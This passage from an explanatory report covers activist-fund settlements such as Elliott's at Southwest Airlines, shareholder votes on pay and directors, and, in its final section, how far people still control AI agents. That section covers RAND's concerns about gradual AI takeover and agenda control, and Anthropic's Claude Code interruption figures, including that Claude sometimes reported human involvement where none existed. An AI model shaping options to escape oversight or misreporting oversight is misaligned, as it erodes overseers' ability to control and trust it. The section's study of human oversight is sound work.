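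Neither calculation is precise. Barclays' count of resignations may exclude ordinary retirements, in which case the baseline is too high. Activists also choose companies that are doing badly, where CEOs are more likely to leave even without an activist, so the baseline may be too low for these companies. Resignations rose by 19% in 2025, while campaigns rose by 23% to 141, so CEOs did not clearly become more likely to resign after a campaign.

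A board may have decided to replace its CEO before an activist fund bought its first share, or the fund may have bought because it expected the change. The one-year window also misses a CEO who leaves after 14 months under pressure from an activist's directors. To establish that a campaign caused an exit, a researcher would need to know what the board was planning before the activist arrived, and only directors' testimony or records such as board minutes are likely to reveal that.

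## Private settlements and Elliott's 2024 campaign at Southwest Airlines

Most activist campaigns never reach a shareholder vote. A growing share end in a settlement, in which the activist stops campaigning and the company usually gives it board seats. *Dancing with Activists* (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,012 hedge fund campaigns that began between 2000 and 2013. Of these, 137 (5%) led to a contested vote and 399 (13%) led to a settlement. Settlements rose from 3% of campaigns launched in 2000 to 21% of those launched in 2013, while contested votes rose from 3% to 6%.

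### Why both sides settle

Bebchuk and colleagues compare a campaign to a lawsuit. Litigants who expect the same verdict can save the cost of a trial by settling for that result. Similarly, if a board and an activist both expect the activist to win two seats, the board can offer two seats and save both sides the cost of a contest. The savings can be large. When the activist fund Trian fought the chemicals company DuPont in 2015, Trian spent $8 million and DuPont spent $15 million.

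Directors also have their reputations to protect, and even those who win a proxy fight may not keep their positions. DuPont's CEO, Ellen Kullman, defeated Trian and resigned five months later.

A board has little reason to settle with an activist who would lose a vote. The odds that a campaign ended in a settlement, rather than in neither a settlement nor a vote, were 85% higher when the activist's stake was above the median. They were 54% lower at companies with more than one class of shares, where insiders often hold the shares with extra votes.

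The evidence on reputation is more mixed. The odds of a settlement rather than a vote were 2.9 times as high when the board's chair was up for election, but they did not clearly vary with whether the CEO was up for election or how many other boards the directors sat on.

Settlements also tend to come late. Of those signed before the first annual meeting after the campaign began, 74% came in the three months before that meeting, when both sides have a better idea of how other shareholders will vote. Those shareholders therefore influence the terms even though they never cast their votes.

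### What a settlement contains

The clothing retailer Charming Shoppes signed a fairly typical agreement with the activist fund Crescendo Partners in 2008. The company enlarged its board from eight directors to eleven, nominated two people the fund wanted and asked shareholders to approve annual elections for every director. It also agreed to reimburse up to $1 million of the fund's expenses, which a challenger can otherwise expect to recover only by winning a vote. In return, the fund withdrew its own nominations and promised to vote for the board's candidates.

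Almost every settlement also includes a standstill, a period in which the activist agrees not to campaign against the board, not to buy more shares, or both. The standstill ends on a fixed date or when a specified event occurs.

Few of the 399 settlements openly required the changes that activists ultimately want:

| Term | Share of settlements |
|---|---|
| New directors | 84% |
| Departure of existing directors | 37.6% |
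| Departure of the CEO | 5.3% |
| A new or larger share buyback | 5.3% |
| Sale or merger of the company | 2.5% |
| Sale of part of the business | 0.5% |

Bebchuk and colleagues give three reasons for this. Some goals are impossible to write into a contract, such as choosing a good successor or accepting an offer from a buyer who has not yet appeared. The activist may also want its directors to see the company's private information before they decide what to do. Finally, a CEO who leaves some months later can avoid the embarrassment of a public firing.

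### CEO departures after a settlement

In 2013 the hedge fund Third Point called for the removal of William Ruprecht, the CEO of the auction house Sotheby's. The two sides settled the day before the annual meeting in May 2014. Third Point got three board seats and Ruprecht kept his job. Six months later Sotheby's announced that he was stepping down "by mutual agreement", and the lead independent director praised his "unwavering dedication".

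Such departures are common. At companies that settled, CEO turnover was about 12% a year before the settlement and 28% in the year after it. At similar companies that no activist had targeted, it was 11%. With that 11% as the baseline, Jenter and Lewellen's formula implies that about 19% of the CEOs who would otherwise have stayed left in the year after the settlement. By the third year, turnover had fallen to 14%.

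CEO turnover also became much more sensitive to poor stock returns after a settlement. Bebchuk and colleagues found no such change after contested votes, although turnover rose by a similar amount. This suggests that boards were choosing to replace CEOs who had performed poorly, rather than replacing CEOs simply to satisfy the activist.

The comparison companies were in the same industries and had similar size, profitability and valuation. Their boards may still have already been more patient with CEOs, but turnover at the companies that settled was not unusually high before the settlements, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

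The evidence that settlements changed the business itself is weaker. Dividends and buybacks rose by just over 1% of the company's market value in the year of the settlement, from a typical level of about 4%. Market valuations improved, but return on assets rose noticeably only in the first year. Companies that settled were also more likely to be sold, but most of that increase disappeared after controlling for the effect of the campaign itself.

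### Elliott's demands and the Southwest agreement

In June 2024 the activist fund Elliott announced an 11% stake in Southwest Airlines. It wanted new directors, a review of the business and the removal of the CEO, Bob Jordan, according to Quartz. It also wanted Gary Kelly, the executive chairman and previous CEO, to leave. Southwest's share price had fallen by more than half in three years.

Southwest adopted a poison pill in July and made its first large concessions on 10 September, the day after meeting Elliott. Koenig (2024) reported that six directors would leave in November and Kelly would retire the following year, but that Southwest intended to keep Jordan. Elliott still asked for a special shareholder meeting on 14 October, and the two sides settled on 23 October.

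| | Elliott's demand | Southwest's September offer | October agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | Jordan leaves | Jordan stays | Jordan stays |
| Executive chairman | Kelly leaves | Retires in 2025 | Retires on 1 November 2024 |
| New directors | Its own candidates | Four, possibly including some of Elliott's candidates | Six, of whom five were Elliott's candidates |

The blog Cranky Flier's *Elliott and Southwest Declare a Truce… For Now* concluded that Elliott did better by continuing the fight than it would have by accepting the earlier offer. But Elliott's candidates held only five of the 13 seats, so they needed support from other directors to change anything. *Southwest strikes deal with Elliott, adds six new board members* (Schlangenstein and Tse, 2024) said the deal preserved Jordan's job "for now, at least".

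Southwest Airlines' *Entry into a Material Definitive Agreement* (2024) sets out the other main terms. Elliott's five candidates would make up at least a third of every board committee, and one of them, Gregg Saretsky, would chair the finance committee. Southwest would cancel its poison pill. Elliott accepted a standstill and a voting commitment that would end by 14 February 2026. If one of the five directors left before then, Elliott could help choose a replacement as long as it still had at least a 3% interest in the company.

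Jordan remained CEO after the agreement ended. In February 2026, Southwest announced that Saretsky and David Cush, another of Elliott's candidates, would leave the board on the 23rd, nine days after the standstill's original end date (Southwest Airlines, 2026). The board shrank to 11 members. When Southwest appointed two more directors in August, Jordan was both CEO and vice chairman (Southwest Airlines, 2026).

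Elliott seems to have done well financially. Elliott Investment Management's *SC 13D/A* (2024) reports that its 61.1 million shares had cost about $1.6 billion, or $26 each. MarketBeat's *Elliott Investment Management L.P. Cuts Holdings in Southwest Airlines Co. $LUV* puts the share price at about $45 in summer 2026 and reports that Elliott had sold about two-fifths of its remaining shares in the first quarter.

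### Seats, job cuts and baggage fees

Southwest had long been known for letting passengers choose their own seats on boarding and check two bags free. Both policies changed within two years of Elliott's arrival, but Elliott deserves more credit for one change than for the other.

| Change | Timing | Evidence of Elliott's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned seats and extra-legroom seats | Announced in July 2024, introduced in January 2026 | Weak. Southwest was studying its seating before Elliott announced its stake, though it committed to the change afterwards |
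| About 1,750 job cuts, or 15% of corporate staff | Announced in February 2025 | Moderate. The cuts came after the new directors joined and fitted Elliott's demand for better financial results |
| Fees for most passengers' checked bags | Announced in March 2025, introduced in May | Stronger. Southwest had defended free bags only six months earlier |

Southwest announced its seating plan three months before it settled with Elliott, and its summary of the agreement does not include the boarding and seating changes as terms. Intelligize's *Southwest Airlines Makes Concessions to Thwart Proxy War* nevertheless lists them among the moves announced with the settlement. Elliott may have hurried the decision to change seating, but it did not give Southwest the idea.

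The baggage fees are better evidence of redirection. In September 2024 Southwest's management told investors that charging for bags would lose more revenue than it earned. The same CEO reversed the free-bag policy less than five months after Elliott's candidates joined the board. Weaker demand for flights in early 2025 may also have contributed, because it left Southwest needing more revenue. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered.

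Southwest Airlines (2026) has since reported record revenue and a wider profit margin for the third quarter of 2026. This improvement is consistent with Elliott having been right about the business, but also with Jordan having been the right person to run it.

Elliott, with about a tenth of the company, replaced much of Southwest's board and hastened the departure of its chairman, Kelly. The usual counts of contested votes and CEO turnover would include almost none of this, because there was no contested vote, the CEO stayed, and Kelly was no longer CEO when he left.

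### The cost to other shareholders

Settlements have a drawback for the other shareholders, who take no part in the negotiations. An activist might win board seats for people those shareholders would not have elected, or persuade the company to buy back the activist's shares at an inflated price, a practice known as greenmail. The index fund manager State Street has raised the concern about board seats.

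Bebchuk and colleagues found little evidence of either problem. When directors who joined through settlements later stood for election, those affiliated with the activist received 1.7 percentage points more support than the existing directors, and independent directors whom the activist favoured received 3.8 points more. Companies privately bought back the activist's shares after only 19 of the 399 settlements. Most paid no more than the market price, and the researchers could not determine the price in the other cases.

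The voting results are not a strong test. Directors usually stand unopposed, and new ones have no record at the company for shareholders to object to. The buyback figures are more convincing, because a greenmail payment would be hard to hide.

Share prices rose by an average of 1.16% more than the market in the five days around a settlement. Investors therefore seem to have preferred settlements to the outcomes they had expected. But this does not show that shareholders would have voted for the same terms.

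An activist can also gain an advantage through information. Southwest and Elliott signed a separate agreement that let the company share confidential information with the fund, including details of upcoming announcements. Bebchuk and colleagues did not test whether such information leaks to traders, but they note that Coffee and colleagues had studied that question.

The board may benefit at shareholders' expense too. Southwest's standstill restrained one of its largest shareholders for up to 16 months, which gave Jordan time to prove himself but would also have protected him if he had done badly. CEO turnover rises sharply in the year after a settlement, so settlements do not generally seem to protect CEOs this way.

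### Negotiations that stay private

Companies must disclose a formal settlement, but many investors get what they want without one. Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998), in *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations*, obtained the letters that the pension manager TIAA-CREF exchanged with 45 companies about governance between 1992 and 1996. TIAA-CREF reached an agreement more than 95% of the time, and in over 70% of cases before shareholders voted on its proposal. The researchers independently confirmed that at least 87% of the companies then took steps to comply.

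These rates are high, but they partly depend on what TIAA-CREF asked for. A company that readily accepts a change to its governance rules may still refuse to replace its CEO or sell a division.

Hermes, a British fund manager owned by BT's pension scheme, often sought larger changes. In *Returns to Shareholder Activism*, Becht, Franks and colleagues (2009) used Hermes's private records and found that its UK Focus Fund intervened mostly in ways that public sources would not have revealed. Replacing the CEO was one important way the fund achieved its aims. The fund outperformed the market, and they attributed most of this to its interventions rather than to stock picking. The study covers only one fund, however, and a less successful one might not have opened its files.

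*Behind the Scenes*, a survey by McCahery, Sautner and Starks (2016), suggests that private contact between investors and companies is widespread. Of 143 institutional investors, 63% said they had held direct discussions with a company's management in the previous five years, and 45% said they had spoken privately to a board without management present. The survey is better evidence of access than of control, since managers can listen to investors without changing anything.

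When managers change course, they may have been persuaded rather than pressured. *Shareholder Collaboration* argues that shareholders increasingly use their power to work with insiders instead of trying to take control from them. Outsiders can't easily tell persuasion from pressure unless the two sides openly disagree, as Elliott and Southwest did.

### How a count of votes can mislead

Because boards can choose to settle, the number of contested votes may fall as shareholders become more powerful. Suppose investors press 100 companies for changes in each of two years. In the second year, other shareholders are more willing to vote against boards, so boards concede wherever they expect to lose:

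| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contested votes | 10 | 4 |
| Contested votes that the investor wins | 5 | 1 |
| Settlements that lead to the change | 5 | 30 |
| Changes after private talks | 5 | 20 |
| Companies that make the change | 15 | 51 |

The number of companies that changed more than tripled, but a researcher who counted only votes would see investors' victories fall from five to one and their success rate fall from 50% to 25%. Investors lost a larger share of the contests that still went to a vote because boards fought only those they expected to win.

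Counting every settlement and private meeting would instead overstate investors' influence. Some boards give an activist a board seat and carry on as before, and others agree only to what they had already planned. We know which companies in the example changed because of the investors, but for real companies researchers have to work that out case by case, as with Southwest's seating policy and baggage fees.

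## Shareholder votes on pay and directors since Citigroup in 2012

Shareholders vote every year, even at companies without an activist campaign. They vote on directors who stand unopposed and, in most years, on top executives' pay. The board nearly always wins, and if it loses it can usually carry on as before. Yet a large minority vote against the board sometimes leads it to change course even when it wins.

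Since 2011, the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, has required major listed companies to hold a shareholder vote on executive pay at least every three years. This vote, known as say-on-pay, is advisory, so a board may pay its executives the full amount even if every shareholder objects.

### How a director can lose and stay

Many American companies elect directors by plurality. The candidate with the most votes wins, so a director with no opponent needs only one vote. Shareholders cannot vote against a director under this rule, so those who object withhold their votes. Other companies require a majority, so an unopposed director can lose.

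Under Delaware law, a sitting director who fails to win re-election stays on the board until a successor takes over or the director resigns. Companies with majority voting usually expect a losing director to offer to resign, but *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala, 2016) notes that the board does not always have to accept.

Their paper opens with a *New York Times* report on two companies. At Cablevision, which the Dolan family controlled, three directors lost elections in both 2010 and 2012 and were still on the board in 2013. At Hewlett-Packard, every director won a majority, but two then resigned and a third gave up the chairmanship. A researcher counting lost elections would find six at Cablevision and none at Hewlett-Packard, although directors left only at Hewlett-Packard.

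Such defeats are rare. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, examined 97,958 director elections at Russell 3000 companies from 2010 to 2014. In 270 of them, or 0.28%, the director failed to win a majority. The committee calls those who remain in office "unelected directors". *Corporate Director Elections and Majority Withhold Votes* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) counts 79 directors at 45 companies who did not win a majority in 2010. Of those companies, 87% disclosed nothing about their boards' process for responding to the votes.

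### Citigroup's pay vote and its CEO's exit

On 17 April 2012 Citigroup became the first big American bank to lose a say-on-pay vote. According to CFA Institute's *Shareowners and Citigroup Differ on Cost of Retaining Vikram Pandit* (2012), 55% of the votes cast were against the pay plan, which gave CEO Vikram Pandit about $15 million for 2011. International Business Times' *Citigroup Shareholders Reject Top Execs' Pay* reports that shareholders cast about 75% of the eligible votes, so the opponents held roughly 41% of all eligible votes. The result did not oblige Pandit to return any money.

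Citigroup's chairman, Richard Parsons, told the meeting that directors would talk to shareholders, understand their concerns "and then fix it", according to The Independent's *Shareholders veto Citigroup chief's pay*. The company later tied more of its executives' pay to measured results, and shareholders approved the next year's plan.

Pandit resigned on 16 October, six months after the vote. He was 55 and left immediately, so his departure would count as forced under Parrino's rules unless he had an acceptable reason for leaving. The *New York Times* later reported that Michael O'Neill, who had succeeded Parsons as chairman, had planned the change for months and had let Pandit choose between resigning and being dismissed.

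It is tempting to credit the vote with his exit, but several other possible causes came before it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Citigroup's shares fall 44% |
| March 2012 | The bank announces that O'Neill will become chairman |
| March 2012 | The Federal Reserve rejects the bank's plan to pay shareholders more |
| 17 April 2012 | Shareholders reject the pay plan, and O'Neill takes over after the meeting |
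| 16 October 2012 | Pandit resigns |

The Federal Reserve's decision was especially awkward for Pandit, who had been promising a higher dividend, according to MPR News' *Citigroup investors give thumbs down to exec pay* (2012). O'Neill's appointment as chairman was not a response to the vote, because the bank had announced it beforehand, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Citigroup’s Pandit Rebuffed Despite Record Revenue* (2012). But O'Neill took over on the day of the vote, so the timing of Pandit's exit cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the new chairman.

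Some CEOs would leave soon after a failed pay vote by chance. Treasury & Risk's *Citigroup to Fix Pandit Pay Plan* (2012) reports that 41 Russell 3000 companies lost pay votes in 2011. At the normal turnover rate of 11.7% a year that Jenter and Lewellen found, two or three of those 41 CEOs would have left within six months even if the votes had no effect.

The vote may still have contributed to Pandit's removal. It showed O'Neill that many shareholders were unlikely to defend Pandit, which would have made removing him less risky. But O'Neill was a new chairman facing a falling share price and an unhappy regulator, so he already had reasons to act. There is much better evidence that shareholders changed Citigroup's pay policy than that they removed its CEO.

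### What dissent predicts for directors

Early research suggested that withholding votes made little difference to directors. Cai, Garner and Walkling (2009) studied 13,384 elections between 2003 and 2005 and found no significant link between a director's votes and later departure from the board, but weak support for directors did predict more CEO turnover. *Investor Perceptions of Board Performance* also links weak support to more CEO turnover, as well as to lower CEO pay and fewer acquisitions. However, large investors may have been pressing these companies in private, which could explain both the low votes and the changes that followed.

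Aggarwal and colleagues used a larger sample of 59,568 unopposed elections from 2003 to 2010. They left out executives, financial firms and utilities, and followed each director to the end of the company's fiscal year. The average director had 5.87% of votes withheld. They looked most closely at the 2,041 directors who had at least 30% withheld.

| What happened after the election | Under 30% withheld | 30% or more withheld |
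|---|---|---|
| The director left the board | 1.93% | 3.11% |
| The director stayed but left a major committee | 8.04% | 10.41% |

A departure rate of 3.11% is about 60% higher than 1.93%, but the difference is only about 24 departures among the 2,041 directors, nearly 97% of whom stayed.

Directors of a troubled company may both attract more dissent and leave more often, so Aggarwal and colleagues compared directors standing at the same company in the same year. Those with more votes withheld were still more likely to leave, and also more likely to lose seats on other companies' boards. *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (Aliuddin 2020) summarises the published version of the study, which covers 83,496 elections up to 2014 and shows the same pattern.

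The study's short follow-up period misses some departures. Seven directors of the jewellery chain Zale stood for re-election in December 2009, and five had left by February 2011. The study counts only the two who left before the fiscal year ended in July 2010.

Losing a majority had a larger effect. Directors who lost one had an estimated 4.5 times the odds of leaving, even after controlling for proxy advisers' recommendations. If about 2% of directors normally leave, that would raise the rate to only roughly 8%.

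Boards also seem to protect their most important members. Lead directors, who head the independent directors, had more votes withheld than their colleagues, but only 1.23% of them left, compared with 2.14% of other directors. Dissent was more likely to lead to a departure at companies with many short-term investors, and less likely where index funds, or other investors that trade as little, held large stakes. This is consistent with Cheffins's doubts about index funds as a source of owner control.

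### Boards that fix the complaint and keep the director

Withheld votes may also change what a board does without removing any directors. Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2018) tested this in *Understanding Uncontested Director Elections*, using 23,844 director elections at S&P 500 companies from 2003 to 2010. Investors seldom publish their reasons for withholding votes, so the researchers took them from the reports of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest proxy adviser. Proxy advisers study companies' ballots and recommend how investors should vote.

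ISS recommended withholding votes in 1,673 cases. Its complaints included directors with ties to the company, excessive executive pay and boards that had ignored shareholders' proposals. Ertimur and colleagues read the following year's documents to see whether the company had dealt with the problem ISS had raised. It had done so in 39.0% to 47.7% of cases, depending on how they counted partial remedies. That rate is high given that the directors almost always won these votes.

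Some of those companies might have changed anyway, so the most useful test is whether they fixed the specific problem shareholders had complained about. Among companies that elected only a third of their directors each year, 4.9% normally switched to annual elections for every director. The rate rose to 36.9% when many shareholders had withheld votes because the board had ignored a successful proposal to switch, but it did not rise when shareholders had withheld just as many votes for some other reason. A general trend, or general unhappiness with the company, would not produce that pattern.

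Withholding votes from directors also swayed some boards that had ignored a proposal with majority support. When ISS complained that a board had done this, the board gave way after the vote on its directors in 48.9% of cases. Usually fewer than half of the shareholders had withheld their votes, yet they succeeded where the earlier majority had failed, probably because the second vote named the directors personally.

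Ertimur and colleagues found no link between withheld votes and departures from the board, even among directors who lost a majority. But their S&P 500 sample could easily have missed the 1.2 percentage point increase in departures that Aggarwal and colleagues found. Only 18 directors lost a majority, and 1,265 had more than 20% of votes withheld. An increase of that size would mean about 15 more departures among the 1,265, which would be hard to detect among thousands of ordinary departures.

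Their results give some support to critics who call these votes symbolic. Companies that addressed the complaint did not perform better afterwards than those that ignored it. ISS focused on matters such as independence and attendance, and seldom considered whether directors had the skills or industry experience to do the job. Shareholders could therefore influence boards, but often on questions that had little effect on company value.

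### The value of having a pay vote

The evidence is more encouraging from the years before say-on-pay became compulsory, when shareholders could propose that a company adopt it. *Say Pays! Shareholder Voice and Firm Performance* (Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, 2016) studied 250 such proposals from 2006 to 2010. Management opposed nearly all of them, and 51 passed.

Companies where the proposal passed easily probably differed from those where it failed badly, so the researchers concentrated on close results. At Verizon in 2007, for example, the proposal won 50.18% of the vote, and the board introduced say-on-pay in 2009. A company where 49.9% voted in favour is probably very similar to one where 50.1% did, except that its board is under less pressure to adopt the policy. Comparing companies just above and just below a threshold is called a regression discontinuity design.

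On the day of the vote, shares rose 1.8% to 2.7% more at companies where the proposal narrowly passed than at those where it narrowly failed. Passing raised the chance of adoption by only 40 to 50 percentage points, because these votes were advisory too. If a 2.4% gain reflects a 50-point increase in the chance of adoption, adoption is worth about 4.8% of the company's value. Cuñat and colleagues estimate it at about 5%.

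CEO pay did not change consistently, so investors were probably not paying for smaller salaries. The researchers think say-on-pay acts as a regular vote of confidence that CEOs work harder to avoid losing. They cite other research in which company performance influenced these votes more than pay levels did. They found no significant effect on CEO turnover, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

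There are reasons to be cautious about the 5% figure. The gain was 1.9% among the 28 proposals within 1.5 percentage points of the threshold, but among the 88 within 5 points it was only 0.4%, which could easily be chance. Cuñat and colleagues explain that investors could predict the less close results and had already adjusted the share price. That is plausible, but the finding then depends on a few dozen votes. The estimated rise in return on assets, 5.1 percentage points when the average company earned 11%, also seems very large for a change that only gave shareholders an advisory vote.

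The study measures the effect of having a pay vote, not of losing one. A CEO who improves because they fear losing the vote will win it easily, so if the study's findings are right, high support could be a sign that the vote is working.

### Why 20% or 30% opposition matters

Most pay plans and directors receive more than 90% support, so 30% opposition is unusual. That figure also understates opposition among outside shareholders if executives and their allies own a lot of stock. If insiders cast 30% of the votes, all for the board, and another 30% go against it, the opponents cast 30 of the remaining 70, or 43% of the votes from outside shareholders. The board can often find out who voted against it. *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal* (2025) notes that shareholder votes are not anonymous, so managers may respond differently depending on who cast them.

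Proxy advisers set thresholds of opposition above which they expect a board to respond. Glass Lewis, the second-largest adviser, expects a response when at least 20% of votes go against the board. ISS looks for one when a pay plan receives less than 70% support. If ISS considers the response inadequate, it may recommend voting against the directors on the pay committee the following year.

Shareholders are almost equally unhappy with a pay plan that gets 69% support and one that gets 71%, but only the company with 69% has to satisfy ISS. Its directors have good reason to do so, because in Ertimur and colleagues' study, a director whom ISS opposed had about 21 percentage points more votes withheld than an otherwise similar one.

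Investors sometimes move from opposing pay to opposing directors. In 2025, more than half of the votes went against the pay plans at 30 Russell 3000 companies, and support for directors fell at most of them, according to Diligent's *US Board Director Support Soars to Record Levels* (2025). Weak pay votes can also attract hedge funds, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* describes such votes as increasingly useful to activists. Even if a vote changes nothing by itself, a challenger can use it to gauge how much support they might attract in a contested election.

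### Whether shareholders are only following the advisers

If investors simply copy ISS, a large dissenting vote shows the adviser's influence rather than the owners' wishes. Votes and ISS recommendations do move together. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that pay plans ISS supported in 2026 won 94.4% of the vote on average, while those it opposed won 73.5%. In the S&P 500 study of directors, ISS had recommended against every director who failed to win a majority.

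These figures do not prove that investors copy ISS, because a bad pay plan may persuade both independently. Investors also withheld more votes when ISS's complaint concerned the whole board (25.5% on average) than when it concerned one director (16.4%). Aggarwal and colleagues found that votes predicted departures even after controlling for ISS's recommendation, and that adding the recommendation to the votes did not improve the prediction.

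The advisers' greater influence may be over which questions shareholders consider. Of the 22,171 directors whom ISS did not oppose, only 104 had more than 20% of votes withheld. An institution with shares in thousands of companies cannot study every director, so it looks closely where an adviser has raised a problem. The proxy adviser is therefore another agent in the chain Strine described between savers and companies.

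### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

Support for boards has risen from an already high level:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for pay plans, to 30 June | Just over 90% | 91.8% |
| Pay plans that failed, to 30 June | 1.4% | Under 1% |
| Median support for pay plans | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Average support for Russell 3000 directors | 95.3%, full year | 95.7%, to 15 May |

The first two rows come from Mercer's *Companies see strong support for executive pay programs through June 30, 2026* (2026). The third comes from ISS, as reported in *ISS Proxy Season Review* (2026), and the last comes from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Director Elections*.

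By 21 May 2026, 18 directors at 14 companies had failed to win a majority, according to Boardroom Alpha. Many companies had not yet held their meetings, so this figure is not directly comparable with the average of 54 a year in 2010–2014. But serious dissent has probably declined. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports that the number of directors with less than 70% support fell by 24% in two years.

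Shareholders became more supportive even though the median S&P 500 CEO received a record $17.2 million. The few revolts were about particular awards. Maister and Sparling found in *2026 Say-on-Pay Results* that 22 S&P 500 pay plans received less than 70% support, and that all five that failed included an unusually large grant of shares or options. Glass Lewis's *Say-on-Pay* (2026) counted only four failures. Two of those companies had also lost in 2025, and their boards had either ignored that defeat or not done enough about it.

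Rule changes make these results hard to compare with older ones. Until 2010, brokers could vote in unopposed director elections on behalf of clients who had sent no instructions, and they usually supported management. If shareholders withhold 25 of 100 votes and brokers cast 15 of the other 75 without instructions, dissent is 25%. Without the brokers' votes, it would be 25 out of 85, or 29%. In Aggarwal and colleagues' study, average dissent against directors peaked at 7.89% in 2009. Brokers' votes lowered that figure, so dissent has probably fallen by more than the drop from 7.89% to about 5% today.

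More recent changes may have discouraged dissent. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that a large investor that makes its support for directors conditional on a specific change may have to file a Schedule 13D, as activists do. ISS and Glass Lewis also face growing political pressure, as Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz (2026) describe in *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress*.

In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped reviewing most companies' requests to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. Companies could have used this to exclude many more proposals, but they omitted 22%, about the same share as the year before, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026). If that share rises, votes against directors may fall, because fewer proposals would pass and boards would have fewer to ignore. About a quarter of ISS's objections in Ertimur and colleagues' study concerned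 boards that had ignored a successful proposal.

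## How often people interrupt Anthropic's coding agent

Shareholders vote once or twice a year, but software can log every time a user stops an AI agent or rejects its work. Those logs might show whether people can still redirect the agents that act for them. In June 2026 Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux worries that thousands of decisions to hand tasks to AI systems could leave people with no real say, even though each decision may be sensible. He would watch how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. A falling override rate might be a sign of a loss of control that no single event would reveal.

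### Control that an override rate can miss

People can override only the recommendations they see. Boudreaux describes a problem he calls agenda control, where an AI system shapes the options before a person chooses among them. For example, if hiring software recommends five of 500 applicants and a manager rejects two of the five, the override rate is 40%, even though the software alone rejected the other 495.

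In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) proposed measures based on decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. These measures do not depend on overrides. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten possible coalitions of the minimum size. If AI systems hold two seats, all ten coalitions include a person. With a third seat, the AI systems form one of the ten by themselves and could decide without any person's agreement.

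This resembles the formal view of corporate control, which is based on who controls the board. It has a similar weakness, because people with a majority of the seats may still approve whatever the AI systems propose. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend assessing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it needed to, which is closer to a test of effective control.

Others doubt that usage figures can show a loss of control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, points out that people who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost any power, since they may be getting more of what they want done. It suggests testing overseers by sending them examples they ought to flag. A reply warns that such tests concentrate on the failures testers expect and may miss others, such as an employee who spots a problem but does not act for fear of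 liability.

Companies may also lack the records to calculate an override rate. A programmer who accepts an agent's code and rewrites it days later has overridden the agent, but the log may show only the acceptance. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) notes that companies' systems often do not link a person's later action to the agent's earlier output. It also describes falling review rates as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, where people approve work without examining it.

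### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Some of the most detailed figures on interruptions concern Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Each such stretch of work is called a turn. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch on full auto-approval.

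Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. This comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, below 50 sessions | Over 40%, at 750 sessions |

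Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Anthropic attributes this to how they supervise it. They let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong, whereas people who approve every action can refuse a bad one in advance and so have little need to interrupt.

This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who stay with the product may also differ from those who leave. The study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions since signing up must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

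Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the agent needed less correction, much as boards might fire few CEOs because they chose good ones. But the success rate relies on judgments by Claude, the AI model behind the agent.

The fall among staff and the rise among customers can both be true, because the staff figure is per session and the customer figure is per turn. Staff could have interrupted just as often per turn in December if their sessions had become shorter. For example, 5.4 interventions in a 60-turn session and 3.3 in a 37-turn session would both be about 9% of turns.

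Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The remaining 32% of interruptions fell outside these common categories. The largest group includes cases where the user had forgotten to mention something, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user thought the agent did badly. Studies of CEO turnover have the same problem when they count retirements and dismissals together. If the largest group's share, also 32%, holds for experienced users, they interrupt about 3% of turns to supply context or corrections.

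The study covers one company's products, and the researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check Claude's classifications because of privacy rules. Programmers can test an agent's work more easily than most people can. A lawyer may need as much expertise to check a contract as to write one, so they may be slower to let an agent run unsupervised.

When Anthropic looked at agents that other companies had built on its models, it found less human involvement in harder work. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

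Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. An instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. Giving an agent more work between instructions is therefore not a reliable sign of weak control.

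A typical session in the June study had about four turns. If interruptions were independent, a 5% rate per turn would mean that about 19% of four-turn sessions included at least one, and a 9% rate would mean about 31% did.

### Objections after the agent has finished

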